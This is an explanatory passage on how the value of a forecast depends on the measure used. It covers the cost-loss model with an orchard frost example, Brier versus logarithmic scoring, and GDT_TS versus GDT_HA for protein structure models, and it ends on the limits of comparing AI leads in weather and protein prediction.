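A better forecast is worth money if it leads someone to make a better choice. The simplest way to calculate how much is the cost-loss model, which Richardson worked on with Tim Palmer in the late 1990s. A user loses L if bad weather comes, but can prevent that loss by paying C beforehand. The user does best by paying whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C ÷ L.

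Suppose an orchard owner would lose $10,000 to a frost and can prevent the damage by spending $2,000 on heating. She should heat the orchard whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. The table compares an older forecast with a newer one on two nights, assuming the newer forecast gives the true probability.

| | Slightly better forecast | Much better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Older forecast | 18% | 60% |
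| Newer forecast | 22% | 95% |
| Expected gain in Brier score | 0.0016 | 0.1225 |
| Choice with the older forecast | Don't heat | Heat |
| Choice with the newer forecast | Heat | Heat |
| Expected saving | $200 | $0 |

When the true chance is 22%, she can expect to lose $2,200 without heating, so spending $2,000 saves her $200 on average. Raising the forecast from 60% to 95% improves the Brier score 77 times as much but saves her nothing, because she would have heated the orchard anyway.

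To compare users, meteorologists put value on a scale from 0 to 1. In ECMWF's *Decisions decisions*, 0 means knowing only how often the event happens, and 1 means having a perfect forecast. If frost comes on 10% of nights and the owner knows nothing else, she never heats and loses an average of $1,000 a night. With perfect forecasts, she would heat only on frosty nights and spend an average of $200. A forecast that reduced her average cost to $600 would have a value of 0.5.

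The value to one user can differ greatly from the average value across users. Suppose many owners each stand to lose $10,000, and their heating costs are evenly spread from $0 to $10,000. The change from 18% to 22% affects only owners whose thresholds lie between those figures, and saves an average of $8 across all owners. The change from 60% to 95% affects many more owners and saves an average of about $613. Both averages equal the possible loss multiplied by half the gain in Brier score. Richardson gives the corresponding result for the 0 to 1 scale, which is that value averaged over users with evenly spread cost-loss ratios equals the Brier skill score.

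Real users aren't evenly spread. People preparing for a disaster often have far more to lose than protection would cost, so they should act even when the probability is low. According to Richardson, the Brier skill score improves little once an ensemble has more than 30–50 members, but these users can benefit substantially from a larger one. If a forecaster uses the share of members as the probability, 50 members can't give a probability between 0 and 2%. That matters to someone who should act at 0.5%, though it would hardly change an average Brier score. Google DeepMind increased its cyclone ensemble from 50 members in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026.

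A forecast's value also depends on its form. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from NCEP, the centre that runs the main US weather models, reports that from three days ahead, an ensemble offered more value than a single forecast at higher resolution.

These calculations all give the potential value, and users may get less. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that users have to choose their thresholds from past forecasts, which may be too few or come from different conditions, and that the probabilities may be unreliable. The calculations also leave out much of what happens in a real emergency. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compared the European Centre's physics-based and learned forecasts for cities, allowing for compounding losses and for people losing trust after repeated false alarms. The forecasts'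 value depended heavily on the assumptions about compounding.

### How the choice of measure changes the distance

GDT_HA, the stricter version of CASP's GDT_TS score, replaces the 8 Å cutoff with one of 0.5 Å. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, GDT_HA is for use when smaller differences matter. The table gives both scores for three invented models of the same protein.

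| Model | Within 0.5 Å | 1 Å | 2 Å | 4 Å | 8 Å | GDT_TS | GDT_HA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 10% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 95% | 67.5 | 46.3 |
| Good | 40% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 100% | 87.5 | 72.5 |
| Very good | 75% | 80% | 88% | 96% | 100% | 91.0 | 84.8 |

On GDT_TS, the good model scores 20 points above the rough one, and the very good model scores only 3.5 points above the good one. On GDT_HA, the same improvements are about 26 and 12 points. The first improvement is almost six times as large as the second on GDT_TS, and about twice as large on GDT_HA.

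Real CASP14 results show a similar effect with a single score. *Protein Structure Prediction* gives average TM-scores (maximum 1) for AlphaFold 2 and the leading expert team, BAKER.

| Targets | AlphaFold 2 | BAKER | Lead | Share of BAKER's shortfall from 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Hardest | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 59% |

AlphaFold 2's lead over BAKER in points was about twice as large on the hardest targets as on the easiest, but AlphaFold 2 removed a larger share of BAKER's shortfall on the easiest. Whether AlphaFold 2 was further ahead on hard or easy proteins therefore depends on whether we subtract the scores or compare the shortfalls.

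Two measures can move in opposite directions. Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020), who assessed high-accuracy models at CASP14, point out that improving the local geometry of a model's backbone can lower its GDT_HA, although this usually wasn't why GDT_HA fell in that round.

The ranking of two forecasters can also reverse. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of ten events a 75% chance, a bold one gives each a 99% chance, and nine of the events happen.

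| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, 75% every time | 0.113 | −39.8 |
| Bold, 99% every time | 0.098 | −47.0 |

The bold forecaster does better on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score, where the one confident mistake accounts for 46 of the 47 points lost. Both scores are strictly proper, so neither result is wrong. The Brier score weights every cost-loss ratio equally, while the logarithmic score gives extra weight to users whose threshold for acting is near 0% or 100%, whom a mistaken 99% forecast hurts most. ForecastBench uses the Brier score and FutureEval uses a logarithmic one, so two systems could rank differently in the two contests even if each made the same forecasts on the same questions in both.

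### Comparing proteins with weather

We can't use any of these units to say whether AI is further above people in predicting protein structures or in predicting weather. Lead time doesn't apply to protein structures. No ordinary people competed at CASP or issued hurricane forecasts, so those fields have no human range. Global weather forecasting has no current human baseline. We could in principle measure both in money, but we would need to know what every user of a protein structure or a hurricane forecast would have done without it.

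A lead can be expressed in years of progress, but the figure is less precise than it looks. AlphaFold 2's lead on the hardest proteins equaled eight years of progress at the rate other groups had been improving. GDMI's nine-hour lead over the official Atlantic track forecast equaled nearly four years at an improvement rate of one day per decade. Either figure could double or halve if a different trend were used.

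The share of error removed is the most obvious common unit, because ångströms and nautical miles cancel out. AlphaFold 2's median error was 66% lower than the next best group's, and GDMI's three-day Atlantic track error was 18% lower than the official forecast's. If we square the errors first, the reductions become roughly 88% and 33%. AlphaFold 2's reduction is larger than GDMI's either way, but this doesn't show that it is further above human level, because the expert teams and hurricane forecasters also used software. We also don't know how much of the error in each field could have been removed.

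Even a large, well-measured lead in prediction wouldn't show that a system can plan or act. In the cost-loss model, the orchard owner already knows her options and what each would cost. In real planning, people have to find the options, work out what their own actions would change, and carry out the plan even when something unexpected happens.

Forecasters also have to decide what to predict. Good Judgment reports that when it tried using AI to write forecasting questions, the AI assumed data existed when it didn't, wrote ambiguous resolution rules, and missed the political context that would make the questions useful. ForecastBench supplies the questions to every system, so a system with these weaknesses could still rank first.
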